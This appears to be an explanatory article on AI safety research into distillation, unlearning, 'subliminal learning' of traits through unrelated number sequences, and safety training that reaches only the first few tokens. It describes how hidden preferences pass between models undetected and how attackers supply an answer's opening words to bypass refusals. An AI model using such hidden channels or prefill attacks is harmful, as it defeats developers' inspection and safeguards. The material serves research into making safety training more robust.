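The distillation loss approached zero for both students. Even so, the former reference model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle did, while the new student learned it at about the oracle's speed. The former reference model was faster at every learning rate.

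Unseen inputs cannot explain this result, because the matching included Korean text. A small remaining divergence is unlikely to explain it either, because the new student's loss also approached zero.

An arithmetic version of the experiment used models with 300 million parameters. The reference model learned all four operations, while the oracle learned only addition and subtraction, with extra English text replacing the multiplication and division data. After it was trained to match the oracle, the reference model again recovered multiplication and division much faster than the oracle or a new student learned them.

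### Why the starting weights decide the result

Once the outputs match the target distribution, the gradient of the divergence is zero and training stops changing the weights. Anything in the network that no longer affects the outputs can therefore remain unchanged.

A model with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose its score for the right year is u × v − 5, and its score for "I don't know" is zero. The weight v is how strongly an inner layer retrieves the year, and u is how strongly the retrieved year affects the answer. The reference model has u = 3 and v = 4, so it gives the right year 99.9% of the time. The oracle has u = 0 and v = 0.1, so it gives the right year 0.67% of the time.

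Suppose the reference model is trained to match the oracle by gradient descent in small steps. Each update changes u in proportion to v, and v in proportion to u, by the same factor, so v² − u² keeps its starting value of 7. The outputs match when u × v is zero, which leaves u at 0 and v at √7, or about 2.65. Training has removed the link between the retrieved year and the answer, but most of the retrieval remains.

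If each model then takes one training step of size 1 on the right year, the probability of giving that year rises from 0.67% to 88% for the former reference model and from 0.67% to 0.68% for the oracle. A student with random starting weights behaves like the oracle because it never had any retrieval for training to leave in place.

### Removing a capability by damaging the weights

Developers rarely have an oracle, since making one requires finding and removing all the unwanted material before pretraining. Lee and colleagues instead used models trained with standard unlearning methods. One method, MaxEnt, trains a model to match a uniform distribution on unwanted material and to preserve its performance elsewhere. In the arithmetic test, MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%.

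These models relearned quickly when fine-tuned. Students trained from random weights on these models' outputs relearned much more slowly, sometimes almost as slowly as the oracle.

Training a new student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues proposed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs):

1. Suppress the unwanted capability with a standard unlearning method.
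2. Copy the suppressed model and replace the copy's weights θ with (1 − α)θ + αβN, where N is random noise like that used to start a new network.
3. Distil the suppressed model into the damaged copy until the copy recovers at least 95% of its performance on the wanted tasks, or has seen all the pretraining data once.

A higher α makes relearning slower but requires more distillation. In the two-weight example, an α of 0.6 with negligible noise shrinks v from 2.65 to 1.06. The same training step then raises the probability of the right year to only 2% instead of 88%. Distillation repairs the damage to wanted abilities because the teacher's outputs still show them, but matching those outputs doesn't require restoring v.

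At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It took 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining, in addition to the compute used to train the original model. The researchers had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

UNDO had a clear advantage over other methods only on the smaller models, and its results were weaker on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. This slowed relearning but lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by an average of 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

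### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A student that shares its teacher's starting weights can acquire more than the teacher's outputs appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design:

1. A system prompt, which gives a model standing instructions, tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal.
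2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. A student that starts as the same model, without the system prompt, trains on the remaining sequences.
4. The researchers ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and less consistently in open models. Nief and colleagues trained and tested the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its default system prompt, which does not mention animals. After the model was trained on 10,000 number sequences, up to 50.4% of its answers mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% at baseline. Some other prompts produced a stronger effect. A person reading the training data could find a wrong answer copied from an imperfect teacher, but could not find this preference.

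Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the effect. A short version of the argument goes as follows:

1. Teacher and student start with the same weights. The teacher takes one small gradient step on an objective of its own, such as favouring owls, which changes its weights by εΔ.
2. On any input, the teacher's output scores now differ from the student's by about εJΔ, where the matrix J describes how the scores respond to changes in the weights.
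3. A small gradient step on the KL divergence moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀFJΔ. The matrix F comes from the divergence and has the property that xᵀFx is never negative.
4. The inner product of the student's move with Δ is therefore a positive multiple of (JΔ)ᵀF(JΔ), which cannot be negative. It is positive whenever the teacher's step changed its output probabilities on that input.
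5. Since Δ is the direction that improved the teacher's own objective, the student's step improves that objective too, or at least does not worsen it, to a first approximation.

The argument works for any input, even one unrelated to owls. But it requires the two networks to start out the same, because otherwise the difference in their outputs also reflects every other difference between them.

It also covers only one small training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied a whole training run, using small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify the digits. The student started with the same initial weights as the teacher, saw only images of random noise, and learned to match the teacher's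 three spare outputs by minimising KL divergence. It then classified real digits correctly 55.3% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

The gradient for matching the teacher was almost perpendicular to the gradient for learning digits, with an average cosine of 0.0075. But the two pointed slightly in the same direction on 78% of the steps, which was enough for the student to learn to classify digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed that shared component, accuracy fell to 10.1% and the student could not classify digits. Yet the KL curves of the two kinds of student were visually indistinguishable, so both matched the teacher about equally well on the outputs measured in training.

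This correction needs labelled digits, so developers could not use it against a trait they did not know about. Adding a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model needs no labels, but it reduced accuracy only to 49.0%.

The teacher must also stay fairly close to the starting point it shares with the student. In a similar experiment in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) trained teachers at different learning rates. When they raised the rate from 0.001 to 0.01, the teacher's accuracy stayed at about 95%, but the student's fell from 50% to chance.

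### When the transfer fails

In language models, some traits do not transfer even when the teacher and student start as the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026). The student learns a similar vector from the number sequences. Cancelling the change along that vector removed more than half of the trait's effect on the student.

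This helps predict which preferences transfer. Of 16 animals tested on Qwen, four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had vectors that never made the original model favour them, and the students did not come to favour them either.

The signal also occupies very little of the text. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work traced it to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training removed most of the transfer.

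A test can easily miss an acquired trait if its system prompt differs from the one used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a student model with a system prompt identifying it as ChatGPT. When they tested it with the same prompt, up to 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves, compared with 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt.

The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they concluded that it is an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small additions to the weights. Blank and colleagues argued that the effect needs an adaptive optimiser, which scales the update for each weight separately. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found a counterexample to both claims. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, a preference transferred when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent.

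Researchers also disagree about whether the teacher and student must share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must. Tang and colleagues found transfer without a shared starting point, but the effect was usually much weaker. The table shows their results for students trained on number sequences. The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's animal, compared with a matched control student. The median covers only students that scored higher than every control.

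| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

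These results do not contradict the theorem, which shows that a shared start is sufficient for a small step, not that it is necessary. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed long training that made the students worse at language in general, which developers would normally avoid.

Both preferences and capabilities can transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student based on a different model had an accuracy of 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

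The shared start seems to matter less in on-policy distillation, where the student sees the teacher's probabilities for every token. Tang and colleagues used reverse KL to train students on text the students had generated, and a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities still included the word. Removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer within one model in a related test that used only the teacher's ten most probable tokens, and eliminated almost all of it in a similar test between two Pythia models of different sizes. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore be ordinary distillation of a difference that developers could have found by inspecting the probabilities instead of the text.

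### Safety training in the first few tokens

Training can also change how an answer begins while leaving most of what could follow unchanged. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that safety training changed the output distributions of Gemma and Llama-2, two families of open models, mainly at the first few tokens. This is where a model starts to either refuse a harmful request or comply with it.

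The chain rule for KL suggests why a model can closely match the target's outputs and still miss the intended behaviour. Suppose the target refuses a harmful request 99.9% of the time and otherwise starts to comply but then stops. A model refuses equally often but never stops once it has started to comply. If the two differ by 5 nats after a compliant opening, this adds only 0.005 nats to the forward KL, because the target produces such an opening only 0.1% of the time. An attacker who can write the first words of the model's answer can force that opening every time, so the full 5-nat difference applies.

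Later work suggests that the model's activations still distinguish harmful answers well beyond the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this signal becomes easy to read when the markers that normally open the assistant's turn are inserted partway through an answer. The signal becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, so a model can continue an answer that its activations mark as harmful.

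Training can also affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that introduces the training data in stages. Its measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100, averaged over three models, was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. The staged models also better resisted attacks that supply the answer's opening words. Shallow safety training therefore commonly results from particular methods and data, and developers can reduce it.

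### Are equal outputs enough?

Someone who only uses a model could reasonably object that its outputs are all that matters. If two models give the same answers, it makes no difference to the user that one retains traces of Korean.

This is correct for a model whose weights never change, on inputs that the comparison covered. Pinsker's inequality shows how strong the guarantee is. Suppose the KL divergence between two models is at most K on every question, and someone asks n separate questions to find out which model is answering. Their best possible guess is right with probability at most ½ + ½√(nK/2). If K is one in a million and they ask 1,000 questions, this limit is 51.1%, barely better than chance.

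A match in outputs is guaranteed only until somebody changes the weights. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and some companies let customers fine-tune their private models. Developers also build new versions by training existing ones further, so a suppressed capability could return without anyone intending it. The guarantee also doesn't cover new inputs, such as a prompt in which an attacker has written the opening words of the model's answer.

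One could widen the objection to include how a model's outputs change under further training. Developers would then have to test those changes too, as Lee and colleagues did with ten learning rates. Such a test can show that a capability is slow to return with the data and methods tried, but it can't show that nobody could restore it. Even the oracle, which had never seen Korean, could learn it from enough text.
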